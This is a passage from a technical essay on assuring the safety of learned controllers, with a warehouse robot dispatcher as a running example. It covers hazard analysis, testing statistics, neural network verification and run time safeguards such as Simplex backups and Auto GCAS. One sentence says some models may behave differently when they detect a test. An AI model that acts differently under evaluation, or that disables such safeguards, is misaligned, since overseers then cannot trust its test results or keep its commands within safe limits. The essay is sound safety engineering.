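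A requirement on a learned controller therefore tends to become advice about training. The remedies Qi and colleagues propose for their emergency brake are examples. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) instead describes a method for automated driving in which the analyst works backward from a hazardous behaviour of the car through the conventional software, stops at the learned components, and limits how often each may make a given error. Engineers can at least test against such a limit, although testing alone cannot confirm very low rates. If a component exceeds its limit, the analysis does not identify what to change.

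Retraining can then invalidate what the analyst did learn about the agent. The National Academies consider retraining a continuing need for any system that will encounter things absent from its training data, such as a new type of vehicle. A programmer who changes one rule can review the changed lines and the code that depends on them, but retraining can adjust weights throughout a network, so new data about one kind of trolley may also change the agent's speed in aisles without trolleys. How much of an analyst's knowledge of an agent typically remains true after retraining is an open question.

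People are also controllers that nobody designed, and STPA has always included them. An analyst cannot read a pilot's process model either, and instead suggests plausible misunderstandings, such as confusion about which mode the autopilot is in. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a similar method for AI, since analysts can often anticipate its hazards by considering how an incompetent or malicious person would behave in the same role. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Within a day, hostile users had taught it to post racist messages, and Bloomfield and Rushby think Microsoft should have foreseen this. But comparing AI with people would not have led an analyst to suspect that a classifier was recognising bears by the snow. Pilots can also describe afterward what they thought was happening, and can follow a new procedure as soon as they learn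 it.

### The same command from two dispatchers

Suppose a robot in the warehouse receives the command "proceed at two metres a second" for an aisle where a worker is picking up a fallen box.

In one version of the warehouse, the dispatcher is a program that engineers wrote. It lets the robot travel at two metres a second whenever a "lane clear" flag is set for the aisle. A door sensor detects the worker and sends a message to remove the flag, but the network is busy and the message arrives three seconds late. By then the robot has travelled six metres toward the worker.

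The analyst can complete the loss scenario. The dispatcher sent an unsafe speed because its process model showed the aisle as clear. The process model was wrong because the flag was out of date, and the program used the old flag because it never checks a flag's age. Engineers can confirm each link in the logs or the source code. They can make the sensor renew the flag several times a second and have the program treat an aisle as occupied if its flag is more than half a second old. With this change, the robot can travel only about a metre on old information, plus the distance it needs to slow down. A reviewer can see that the new check applies to every aisle and every robot.

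In the other version, the dispatcher is a trained network. It sends the same command for the same aisle, but the engineers find in the logs that the report of the worker arrived on time and all the other data were correct. They feed the network the same inputs again and get the same speed, so this was not a random fault. They then change one input at a time, much as the National Academies suggest altering irrelevant inputs to find out whether a model relies on accidental cues. The speed drops to half a metre a second if fewer orders are waiting. It also drops if another robot, two aisles away, is carrying a lighter load. Neither has anything to do with the worker's safety. In past records, most of the unsafe commands came when many orders were waiting, but so did thousands of safe ones.

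The analyst can write that the dispatcher sometimes sends excessive speeds when there is a backlog, but this doesn't explain why it happens or identify which other situations are affected. The developers can add examples with a backlog and retrain the network, which may then choose a safe speed in this case. They still won't know whether they have removed the cause or only corrected this case, and they will have to recheck all the cases that used to be safe.

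Some hand-written dispatchers are also hard to follow. One that calculates the best schedule for 20 robots may choose a speed for reasons no engineer could reconstruct from memory. But its objective and limits are written down, and an engineer can add another limit that the calculation must satisfy.

### FMEA and fault trees for an end-to-end model

FMEA and fault trees need separate parts that work or fail. *HySAFE-AI* (Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues, 2025), a case study from Nvidia, gives three reasons why both methods are unsuited to end-to-end driving models. They use discrete failures, but information inside the network varies continuously, and a "failure" there is a statistical deviation. They also need traceable causes, but the network has millions of interacting parameters. Finally, they rely on stable behaviour, but a network's behaviour depends on its recent inputs and surroundings.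 In an ordinary fault tree, the whole model would be a single node, perhaps labelled "model chooses a dangerous path", with no causes beneath it.

Pitale and colleagues try to make the methods work by looking inside the model. They combine two published research designs into a reference architecture. An encoder compresses the camera images, further stages predict how the scene will develop, and a planner turns the result into a path. They then apply FMEA to these elements, matching standard guide words to failures typical of AI. For example, "incorrect value" covers hallucination, such as a car detecting a pedestrian who is not there.

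Each failure gets a score from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs and for how hard it is to detect. Multiplying the three gives a risk priority number. These are four of the eight failures in the study:

| Failure | Before | Mitigation | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-precision arithmetic produces phantom obstacles | 9 × 7 × 4 = 252 | A monitor that estimates the network's uncertainty | 9 × 7 × 1 = 63 |
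| The model mispredicts how other road users will move | 9 × 7 × 4 = 252 | Checks that the planned path is consistent over time | 9 × 7 × 1 = 63 |
| The training data lack new road users, such as e-scooters | 9 × 6 × 4 = 216 | Continual collection of new examples | 9 × 6 × 1 = 54 |
| Low-precision arithmetic hides the edge of the road | 10 × 5 × 3 = 150 | Training that simulates the lower precision | 10 × 5 × 1 = 50 |

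The list of failures is useful. For example, it includes a planner that proposes a 90-degree turn at highway speed, which leads directly to a remedy outside the network, a check based on the vehicle's physics. The scores are much weaker evidence. Pitale and colleagues base the original scores on expert judgement and report no experiment to support the improved ones. All eight mitigations change only the detection score, and each brings it to 1, the best possible value. Yet some of these mitigations don't detect anything. For example, training that simulates lower precision should make a failure rarer, so it should change the occurrence score.

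The case study's fault tree has a related problem. With a monitor added, an accident requires both the model and the monitor to fail, so the tree joins the two failures with an AND gate. Multiplying their probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent, and engineers have no feasible way to confirm that. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the problem with two systems that each fail once in 10,000 uses, which would fail together once in 100 million if they were independent. But some situations are hard for any system to interpret. In one San Francisco accident, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and pushed them beneath a Cruise robotaxi, which dragged them along the road. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included this. A model and a monitor that both learned from ordinary traffic might both misinterpret it.

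The basic events also need failure rates, and a learned agent has no fixed rate. Suppose the dispatcher commands too high a speed in 1 of every 100 cases in which a person is in the aisle, and never otherwise. If people are present for 1% of commands, the overall rate is 1 in 10,000. If new packaging makes boxes fall more often, so that people are present for 20% of commands, the rate rises to 1 in 500, although the dispatcher has not changed. Adding "person in aisle" to the tree as a separate event would not give the dispatcher a fixed rate, because the figure of 1 in 100 is itself an average over backlogs, loads and floor plans, and it will change when they do. The National Academies describe this effect in medical imaging, where a system's error rate often rises when it moves from a university hospital to one with a different mix of patients.

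### Assuming that the agent may command anything

The main response to these difficulties is to stop trying to explain the agent, assume that it can issue any command at any time, and place every safety constraint outside it. Bloomfield and Rushby call the general approach the dependability perspective. In its pure form, the safety argument does not rely on good behaviour by the learned component. They compare this to how engineers have long handled bought-in software of uncertain origin in critical systems. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) recommends a similar design for AI in safety-related systems, with a robust architecture around the AI and a backup that uses no AI.

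The assumption makes step 4 much easier. In the warehouse, the analyst supposes that the dispatcher commands ten metres a second toward a worker and asks what happens next. The motion controller should reduce the speed to the allowed maximum, the scanner should detect the worker, and the brakes should stop the robot in time unless the floor is wet. These responses all depend on equipment that people designed. FMEA and fault trees become useful again because a brake circuit has parts, failure modes and failure rates.

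Requirements also become easier to implement. A programmer can turn "The motion controller shall not carry out a speed above two metres a second" into code, and a reviewer can check it. Because the analysis does not depend on how the dispatcher chooses speeds, it remains valid after each monthly retraining, as long as the dispatcher's commands and the lower layers stay the same. This may be the greatest benefit for a company that retrains often.

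The lower layers may need runtime assurance, a separate mechanism that checks commands during operation and replaces or alters unsafe ones. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an uncrewed aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. Conventional navigation and guidance systems can detect when the aircraft is about to leave and take over, regardless of what the learned pilot commands.

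*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, by Yining Hong, Christopher Timperley and Christian Kästner, extends the idea to everyday software. They treat a learned model as an inherently "unreliable" module and argue that developers should use hazard analysis to design controllers around it, such as input checks, user interface changes, monitoring and human oversight. Their example is a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. With the help of a language model, they listed 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. Analysing all the losses for hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars.

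They then designed controllers for three of the 50 hazards: poor personalisation, no central monitoring system, and no way for users to withdraw consent to data collection. They analysed one control action, a decision by the app's data scientists to change the language model or its prompts, and found that nothing in their design ensured that an operator would regularly look at the monitoring dashboard. They proposed automatic alerts, a procedure for reducing false alarms, and a named person to check on the operator each month.

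So hazard analysis can improve a system around a model that nobody understands. The example is a weaker test of whether outside controllers can contain the model, because Hong, Timperley and Kästner did not analyse the model's outputs as commands. They pursued three of their 50 hazards. One they did not pursue is that the app recommends trails during hazardous conditions, which could kill someone. A simple check could block any trail that the park authorities have closed, but it would be much harder to block an open trail that is too exposed for a particular hiker in that afternoon's weather.

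### Where the assumption stops helping

The two trails differ in how much information a safeguard needs. Let *c* be a command and *x* the full situation in which the agent gives it. A safeguard has only partial measurements *y* of *x*. If it has to guarantee safety, it can let *c* through only if *c* is safe in every situation consistent with *y*. The less it measures, the more situations remain possible and the fewer commands it can accept.

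In the warehouse, a safeguard can use a scanner to check whether the zone ahead of a robot is empty. When it is, the safeguard can allow two metres a second, so the dispatcher remains useful. Without a scanner, the safeguard would have to hold every robot to a speed that is safe right beside a person.

The blocked escape route is harder. If a robot is standing in the route during an alarm, leaving it there is unsafe, but moving it may also be unsafe if people are hurrying past. A safeguard with no information about the alarm or the people has no safe option. Engineers could give it the alarm signal and the scanner data, but it would also need information about where the robot can go, and it would start to become a second dispatcher. Blocking commands also doesn't help when the agent fails to send a command that is needed. "Any command at any time" has to include no command at all, so something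 other than the agent must be able to move the robot.

Cars have this problem on a larger scale. A conventional emergency brake can guard against some forward collisions, but Bloomfield and Rushby cite US data that sort 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories. Stopping is not always safe, and San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency responders. A safeguard that handled more of these situations would need to recognise vehicles, people and road markings, which usually requires machine learning. Its measurements *y* would then come from another component that nobody can fully explain.

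Bloomfield and Rushby are "torn" between conventional safeguards, which engineers can verify but which intervene crudely, and learned ones, which behave more acceptably but cannot be verified to the same standard. They prefer designs that use both. A learned safety layer deals with most problems early, and a simple verified backup acts only when that layer has failed. Safety then depends on the backup, but the designers still rely on the learned layers to keep emergency stops rare enough for the system to be practical.

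For agents that act through software tools, assuming that any command may be issued in any context can tell an analyst little. Deleting a file is harmless if nobody needs it and disastrous if it is the only copy of a patient's record. Whether a message is safe depends on its content, who reads it and what they do next. No single measurement separates safe commands from unsafe ones as a scanner does for speed. A safeguard must either refuse every deletion or judge each one, and judging them may take as much knowledge of the situation as the agent has. An analyst who makes the assumption will produce a table that correctly lists nearly every command as unsafe somewhere but does not help anyone decide what to allow.

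Designers can sometimes avoid this by changing the commands. If the agent can only move files to an archive from which staff can restore them, its worst choice wastes someone's time but does not destroy the files. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest the same approach for an autonomous shuttle bus, which would not need sophisticated AI perception if it ran on its own isolated track. The resulting system is less capable, since a bus on a track cannot go wherever its passengers want.

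## How much can testing and formal verification make up for?

Even when engineers cannot read the rule a learned agent follows, they can run the agent through many situations and count the failures, or prove mathematically that its outputs stay within a limit for every input in some range. Each method supports only certain claims.

### Experiments in place of a readable rule

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to agents trained by reinforcement learning. Step 1 stays the same. In step 2, analysts divide the agent's mission into phases, because they cannot divide the agent into parts. They identify the phases from the order of events in successful missions, from groups of situations in which the network's internal activity looks similar, or from expert knowledge. The agent still learns the whole mission at once, but testers examine it one phase at a time, with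 a separate scenario and score for each.

Step 3 applies the usual four types of unsafe control action to whole behaviours, such as "avoid the obstacle", instead of single commands. In step 4, testers introduce disturbances such as noisy or blocked sensors, motors that respond late, wind, fog and moving obstacles, and record which ones coincide with failures. Developers then either restrict the agent to conditions in which it performed well, or change its reward and training and repeat the process from step 2.

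In the warehouse, the phases might be leaving an aisle, using the main lane, crossing a junction and approaching a packing station. Testers could delay the reports about people or make the floor slippery, and see how the robots' speeds and distances change. They would discover the effect of a backlog on speed only if they thought to vary the number of waiting orders.

### The drone study

Senczyszyn and colleagues try the method on a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. The drone must keep to a top speed of 15 metres a second, stay at least 0.25 metres from any obstacle, and deliver within 0.5 metres of the target. After 20 million training steps, the team tested the obstacle avoidance phase, in which the drone starts on one side of a tree and must reach a point on the other side. They ran 20 episodes per condition. The last column of the table shows a standard statistical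 calculation, explained below.

| Condition | Successful runs | Highest failure rate that fits the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| One tree, still air | 20 of 20 (100%) | 14% |
| One tree, wind of 2.25 m/s | 20 of 20 (100%) | 14% |
| One tree, wind of 4.5 m/s | 19 of 20 (95%) | 22% |
| One tree, wind of 9 m/s | 11 of 20 (55%) | 65% |
| One tree, wind of 18 m/s | 8 of 20 (40%) | 78% |
| Three trees, still air | 18 of 20 (90%) | 28% |

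The tests found a real weakness. If a 9 m/s wind made no difference, all nine failures would fall in the windy runs by chance only about once in 1,600 times. The smaller differences, such as 20 successes against 19, could easily be due to chance. The strongest wind is faster than the drone's speed limit, so some of those failures may reflect the limits of the aircraft more than a flaw in the network.

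However, the success rate does not measure safety. In still air the drone reached its target every time, but it broke the minimum separation from the tree, which is the first hazard on the study's list. The runs counted as successes because nothing worse followed, but a sudden gust could have caused a collision.

Senczyszyn and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the agent is safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 m/s, provided the obstacles do not vary in size. This conclusion is hard to accept because the agent broke the separation constraint in the easiest condition and failed one run in 20 at 4.5 m/s. The tests also covered only wind and the arrangement of trees, not the sensor and motor faults that the method lists.

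The study attributes most of the failures to avoidance manoeuvres of the wrong strength. That describes the unsafe action but doesn't explain why the network produced it. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that they can correlate conditions with failures but have only a limited understanding of the causes.

To correct the weaknesses, they added increasingly windy training stages of three million steps each and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. They left the results to future work, so there is no evidence yet that retraining made this drone safer. They would also have to repeat the tests for every phase on a retrained drone, because a change that helps it avoid trees could make its landings worse.

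### What a run of successes can show

Suppose each run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of *n* successes in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that still fits a perfect result at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For 20 runs, *p* is 0.139, so an agent that fails about one run in seven would still pass all 20 runs one time in 20. When *p* is small, it is close to 3/*n*. Showing a failure rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 runs without a failure, and below 0.1% about 3,000.

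The same calculation applies to hours of operation. To show at 95% confidence that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours, engineers need about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at once, the test would still take about 340 years.

Commercial aircraft have to meet a target of this size. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that no catastrophic failure should occur in the working life of all aircraft of one type, which is up to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each. This implies a rate of about one failure per billion hours. Their own estimate of the testing needed is one billion hours, because they use a less demanding rule: after *n* hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another *n* hours without one is about 50–50.

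These calculations assume that the runs are independent. Twenty flights past the same tree in the same wind are closer to one test repeated 20 times, and if the simulator produced exactly the same flight each time, they would give no more information than a single run. Independence is also a problem in the warehouse, where 20 robots running day and night accumulate 14,400 robot-hours in a 30-day month. If those hours were independent and free of failures, they would show a failure rate below about one in 4,800 hours. But one dispatcher commands all 20 robots, so a single situation that it handles badly can affect many of them, and the number of independent hours is smaller than 14,400.

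The calculations also assume that conditions stay the same, so a change such as more fallen boxes makes the old failure rate invalid. When the developers retrain the dispatcher at the end of the month, they have to restart the count from zero. Some models may also behave differently when they can detect a test, and then even many successful tests would be misleading.

Bloomfield and Rushby add two requirements. The tests must be a random sample of the situations that will occur in service, and the rule for deciding whether a run succeeded must be correct. The drone study did not meet the second requirement, since it counted runs that broke a safety constraint as successes. Bloomfield and Rushby say that showing even a failure rate of one in 1,000 this way is very demanding, and that the usual benchmark tests of AI systems do not qualify.

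### What Bloomfield and Rushby propose instead

Aircraft reach their safety targets because engineers examine the design and construction of a system as well as testing it. The examination makes them confident that the system contains few or no faults, and testing then adds to that confidence. If they are 95% confident that there are no faults, they can use conservative Bayesian inference to conclude, after *n* hours without a failure, that another 10*n* hours without one are likely.

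Engineers can also build up the evidence in stages. If a new system will run for 100,000 hours in its first year, they need evidence for only that year, which takes 10,000 hours of testing. Ten copies could complete the tests in about six weeks. A successful first year then provides evidence for the second, when more copies are in service. The engineer Philip Koopman criticises this approach when it starts from tests and experience alone. He also points out that early users bear more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby agree about the early users, but consider the approach ethical if the risk is already tolerable on the first day.

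The simple safeguards that Bloomfield and Rushby place around a learned agent can benefit from the tenfold multiplier, but the agent itself cannot benefit in the same way because nobody can examine its design for faults.

The warehouse example shows how much testing a safeguard can save. If the owners want the robots to endanger a person no more than once in a million hours, testing the whole system would take about three million hours without a failure. But the system would also meet that target if the dispatcher needed the protective stop no more than once in 100 hours and the stop failed no more than once in 10,000 uses, since multiplying the two gives one failure in a million hours. To support the figure for the dispatcher, engineers would have to run it for 300 hours without needing the stop. To support the figure for the stop, they would need about 30,000 successful trial stops, or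 fewer if inspecting the circuit had already given them confidence in it.

The trial stops have to resemble the real ones, though. If the dispatcher sends robots too fast toward people mostly in places where the scanner has a poor view, the stop will fail more often than once in 10,000 uses.

Nuclear power stations use a similar three-layer arrangement. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range, and a shutdown system stops it if the first two fail. Engineers need the most confidence in the shutdown system, but the limitation system is still useful because it makes shutdowns rarer. The learned safety layer that Bloomfield and Rushby favour for AI systems would play this middle role, so modest confidence in it would be enough. They also suggest using several backup controllers, each for a small operating domain, with a verified detector to choose between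 them. For example, a car might use radar and emergency braking in dense traffic, but cameras and speed control on a highway.

They also recommend safety performance indicators, which measure how often a system breaks some lesser rule while in service. Their example is a self-driving car that should keep one metre away from pedestrians. Coming closer does not injure anyone, but frequent breaches suggest that the sensors or the safety argument is at fault. The rate at which the drone breaches its minimum separation could serve as such an indicator, and so could the number of protective stops per thousand hours in the warehouse. These events are much more common than injuries, so they give useful information much sooner.

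### What a proof about a network establishes

Testing covers a sample of inputs, whereas formal verification covers every input in a chosen region. Suppose a very small network sets a robot's speed *v* near people. Its inputs are the distance *d* to the nearest person, from 0 to 2 metres, and the backlog *b*, from 0 (no waiting orders) to 1 (a full queue). It has two internal neurons, *h₁* and *h₂*:

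- *h₁* = max(0, *d* + *b*)
- *h₂* = max(0, *d* + *b* − 1)
- *v* = 0.2 + 0.3*h₁* − 0.3*h₂*

The property to prove is that *v* never exceeds 0.5 metres a second for any *d* and *b* in these ranges.

A verification tool might start by finding limits for each neuron separately. Since *d* + *b* lies between 0 and 3, *h₁* is at most 3 and *h₂* is at least 0, so *v* is at most 1.1. This limit is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it combines the largest *h₁* with the smallest *h₂*, which can't occur together. The tool therefore splits the problem into two cases. If *d* + *b* is 1 or less, *h₂* is 0 and *h₁* is at most 1, so *v* is at most 0.5. If *d* + *b* is more than 1, *h₂* is *h₁* − 1, so *v* is exactly 0.5. The property holds in both cases, and therefore for every input. If it were false, the tool could find an input that breaks it for developers to examine.

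*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best tools have converged on this combination of finding limits and splitting cases, and run it on graphics processors. The difficulty is that each neuron of this type can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them could have up to 2³⁰⁰. Tighter limits let a tool rule out most cases without checking each one.

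A proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. When a person is right beside the robot (*d* = 0), this network sets the speed to 0.2 metres a second if there is no backlog and 0.5 if the queue is full. Both speeds are within the limit, but the robot moves faster next to a person because orders are waiting. To catch this, someone would have to state a second property, such as that a larger backlog never increases the speed near a person. Verification therefore depends on hazard analysis to supply the right properties.

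The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Here *v* can equal the limit exactly, so a rounding error could push it slightly over. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same input could break a property on one computer and satisfy it on another. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes stricter checks that use one fixed software version. These make the results repeatable, but they do not remove the difference between exact and rounded arithmetic. Engineers can allow for rounding by proving a slightly stricter limit than they need.

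### Which networks the tools can handle

The 2025 competition included networks of very different sizes:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for simple control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | The system keeps within its constraints from every state in a given range |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | The turn advisories meet ten requirements |
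| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | The label stays the same when every pixel changes very slightly |
| Image classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | The label stays the same under small changes to the image |
| A large image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | About 150,000 | The label stays the same when one pixel, several, or all of them change |

A network can be included in the competition even if the tools don't solve every problem about it. The best tool settled 2,575 problems in the main track, proving 1,493 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,082.

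The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty. If only one pixel can change, a network with 138 million parameters may be easier to verify than a much smaller one in which every input varies. Transformers, the design behind current language models, are harder to verify because they contain more complicated operations, so the competition used versions with only two or three layers. These classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. A language benchmark was even more limited. The tools had to verify only a classifier with about 4,000 parameters, not the language model that turned each sentence into numbers for it.

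Verification tools can make mistakes. In the main track of the 2025 competition, three of the seven tools returned at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a correct one. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues still described neural network verification as an open problem.

Verification is therefore most realistic for small controllers with few inputs. A dispatcher that chose each robot's speed from five measurements might be small enough to verify, but an agent built on a large language model is not. When a verifiable controller is retrained, the tool can check the new network, so retraining is less of a problem for verification than for an analyst. The competition allowed 116 seconds for each collision-avoidance problem. A company could run such checks every month and refuse to install a dispatcher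 that fails them.

### From a network to a whole system

The small network above keeps its speed command at or below 0.5 metres a second when *d* is two metres or less. The hazard depends on the actual distance between the robot and a person. If a sensor misses the person, *d* is wrong, and the network may command a high speed while still satisfying the proven property. If the wheels slip, the robot does not travel at speed *v*. A series of commands that are each within the limit can still drive the robot into the person.

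Some tools narrow this gap by analysing the network together with equations for the process it controls. In one problem from *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car's acceleration. The car ahead suddenly slows down, and the tool has to show that for the next five seconds the distance between the cars, in metres, stays at or above 10 + 1.4 × the following car's speed in metres a second. The following car starts at 30 to 30.2 metres a second, and the car ahead at 32 to 32.2.

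This is closer to what a hazard analyst needs, because the property concerns the distance between the cars, not just the network's output. A successful proof would cover every starting point in those ranges, but not what happens after the first five seconds, on a wet road, or if the car ahead brakes harder than modeled.

Another problem involves a network that advises a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The pilot is the lower layer, and the model represents them by rules for how they accelerate after each piece of advice. It also assumes that the other aircraft holds a constant horizontal course. If the pilot ignores the advice or the other aircraft turns, the proof no longer applies. The timing can also differ from the real system's, since one of the four tools, immrax, treats every network as if it updated its commands continuously, although the controllers in these problems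 update them at intervals.

Proofs about networks that process camera images have a more basic limitation. They usually show robustness, meaning that small changes to an image do not change the network's answer. Bloomfield and Rushby object that engineers really need the network to perceive the world accurately. A robust network could still fail to recognise a pedestrian. Bloomfield and Rushby also note that the methods have not scaled to the object detector of a self-driving car. In their view, verifying properties of a network is often closer to static analysis, in which a tool checks a program for certain kinds of error, than to proving the whole program correct.

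A proof about the network may not be necessary where a lower layer can enforce the same limit. If the motion controller received *d*, it could cap the speed at 0.5 metres a second itself, and the cap would remain each time the network was retrained. The proof would still be useful to show that the cap would rarely be needed.

### Has interpretability explained any unsafe commands?

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network's internal activity represents and how it leads to an output. If they succeeded, their work could supply the missing reason in a loss scenario, but so far it has contributed little to the analyses described here. In one step of RL-STPA, analysts use interpretability techniques to find critical decision points, but the drone study reports no findings from that step and bases its explanations on flight paths and wind speeds.

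Even where researchers have matched groups of neurons to concepts, those concepts may not be human ones. Bloomfield and Rushby cite work that found significant differences between the concepts that language models and people form. So if a group of neurons is active when a person is nearby, an analyst can't assume that it represents "person". It might respond to something that usually accompanies people, such as a fallen box.

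Counterfactual explanations are easier to obtain. They describe what would have changed a decision, for example that a bank would have approved a loan if the applicant had earned $5,000 more. The engineers had such an explanation when they found that the dispatcher would have chosen a lower speed if fewer orders had been waiting. These explanations do not reveal how the network reached its decision, and Bloomfield and Rushby warn that they can be manipulated.

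They can still suggest what to check next. Some of the 2025 verification problems concern whether increasing one input can ever move the output in the wrong direction. If the part of the dispatcher that sets speeds were small enough, engineers could check in the same way whether a larger backlog ever increases the speed near a person. They could then reject any retrained version that fails, even if they never learn why the original network behaved as it did.

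## Which physical limits can lower layers enforce?

Tests and proofs come before a dispatcher goes into service. Afterward, run time assurance in the lower layers checks each command as it arrives and replaces or alters unsafe ones.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes run time assurance as a filter that takes the system's current state and the main controller's proposed command, then outputs the command that reaches the machine. The main controller can be a neural network, a conventional program or a person, because the filter doesn't depend on how the controller works.

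### The difference between allowed and safe

The allowed set contains every state that currently breaks no safety constraint, but in some of these states an accident is already inevitable. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car is two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit anything, but no driver could stop it in time. The safe set contains only the allowed states from which a controller can keep the system within its constraints from then on.

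For the warehouse robots, the difference comes down to stopping distance. Suppose a robot's brakes take effect 0.3 seconds after the scanner detects an obstacle, and then slow the robot by 2 metres a second every second (2 m/s²). At speed *v*, the robot covers 0.3*v* metres during the delay and *v*²/4 metres while braking:

stopping distance = 0.3*v* + *v*²/4

If the scanner detects obstacles 3 metres away, the stopping distance can't exceed 3 metres, which limits the speed to about 2.9 m/s.

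Suppose a robot is 2 metres from an obstacle and travelling towards it at 2.5 m/s. Its state is allowed because it has hit nothing, but it is not safe because the robot needs 2.3 metres to stop. Even with full braking, it will hit the obstacle at about 1.1 m/s. The highest safe speed at that distance is about 2.3 m/s.

A set of states is control invariant if, from any state in it, the actuators can keep the system in the set. The allowed set in this example is not control invariant, because the robot can be in it and be unable to avoid leaving it. The set of states from which the robot can still stop in time is control invariant, because a robot that begins braking in time remains able to stop. A safeguard has to keep the system inside a control invariant set, because if it waits until the robot is about to break the constraint itself, it will act too late.

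Engineers can write the safe set as a formula for a robot on a straight line, but for a machine with many moving parts they often can't, or can find only a formula that covers a small portion of the safe states. They can instead choose an emergency manoeuvre in advance and simulate it during operation. If the simulated machine reaches a known safe condition without breaking a constraint, the current state is safe.

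### Clamps and interlocks

The simplest mechanism is a clamp, which replaces any command outside a fixed range with the nearest value inside it. If the range is 0 to 2 m/s, a command of 10 m/s becomes 2 m/s. A clamp uses no information about the robot's surroundings, so very little in it can be wrong, but it also can't adjust to them. It would still allow 2 m/s with a worker 1 metre away, even though the robot needs 1.6 metres to stop from that speed.

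An interlock allows an action only when a certain condition holds. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an elevator that can't open its doors while moving or move while its doors are open. A lock that admits one robot at a time to a junction is also an interlock, and it prevents collisions that no clamp can prevent.

The interlock still has to allow for momentum. A robot travelling at 2 m/s will slide into the junction if the interlock blocks it when it is only 1 metre away. The interlock has to act while the robot is at least 1.6 metres away, so an interlock on moving machines depends on the same stopping distance as the safe set.

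### Switching to a backup controller

In the Simplex architecture, a monitor watches an unverified main controller, and a switch hands control to a backup controller when necessary. The backup controller is simple and verified, and it only has to keep the system safe. For each command, the safeguard takes three steps:

1. It predicts the state that the system will be in a moment later if it carries out the command.
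2. It checks whether that state is in the safe set.
3. If so, it passes the command on. If not, it uses the backup controller's command instead.

Suppose a safeguard checks a robot every 0.1 seconds, and the dispatcher orders the robot to keep going at 2 m/s toward a fallen box. When the robot is 1.9 metres away, the safeguard predicts that it will be 1.7 metres away at the next check. That is more than the 1.6 metres it needs to stop, so the command passes. At 1.7 metres, the predicted distance is 1.5 metres, so the safeguard brakes at once and the robot stops about 10 centimetres from the box. The method works because the safeguard accepts a command only if the backup controller can still brake in time afterward, whatever the next command is.

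Braking to a halt is a good backup for a ground vehicle, but an aeroplane has to keep moving, so its backup controller might fly it in circles in clear airspace. A spacecraft's backup controller might put it into an orbit that needs no fuel and avoids other craft.

Designers also have to decide when the main controller gets control back. If this happens as soon as the state is safe again, an agent that repeats its bad command will trigger the backup again almost immediately. This rapid switching, called chattering, makes the ride rough and wears out the actuators. A latched design avoids it by keeping the backup in control until a further condition holds, such as a clear path or a person's approval.

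### The Auto GCAS rescue of May 2016

The best-known rescue by a system of this kind involved a human pilot. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 over Arizona at more than 400 knots passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed him three times to recover.

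At about the time of the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over. It rolled the aircraft level, pulled up, and completed the recovery less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The US Air Force had begun fitting the system to these jets less than two years earlier.

Auto GCAS is a Simplex design. It repeatedly predicts the path of its recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. When the predicted path comes too close to the ground, it carries out the manoeuvre, then returns control once the aircraft is clear. It works the same way whether the pilot is unconscious, distracted or mistaken, and would do so if a learned agent were flying instead.

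Hobbs and colleagues explain that the system's first requirement was to do no harm, its second was not to interfere with the pilot, and only its third was to prevent collisions. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary intervention would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The engineers therefore had to work out how late the system could act. In a 1995 study, pilots dived toward the ground and began recovering when they felt they had to. From the results, the engineers decided that an intervention was not a nuisance if it came within the last 1.5 seconds before it would be too late to recover.

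These requirements limit what Auto GCAS can guarantee. It does not intervene during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when a part it depends on has failed. Pilots can also interrupt a recovery, choose a setting with smaller safety margins, or switch the system off. These options are reasonable for a trained pilot who has a mission to fly and wants to survive it. Letting a learned agent switch the system off would be much harder to justify, because the limit would then hold only while the agent left the system on.

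### Making the smallest safe change

A Simplex safeguard either accepts a command or discards it. A barrier filter instead looks for the safe command closest to the one that the main controller wanted. At each moment, it solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise (*u* − *u*₀)² over all *u* in *U*, subject to ∇*h*(*x*)·(*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*) + *α*(*h*(*x*)) ≥ 0

The symbols have the following meanings:

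- *x* is the current state, such as a robot's distance from an obstacle and its speed.
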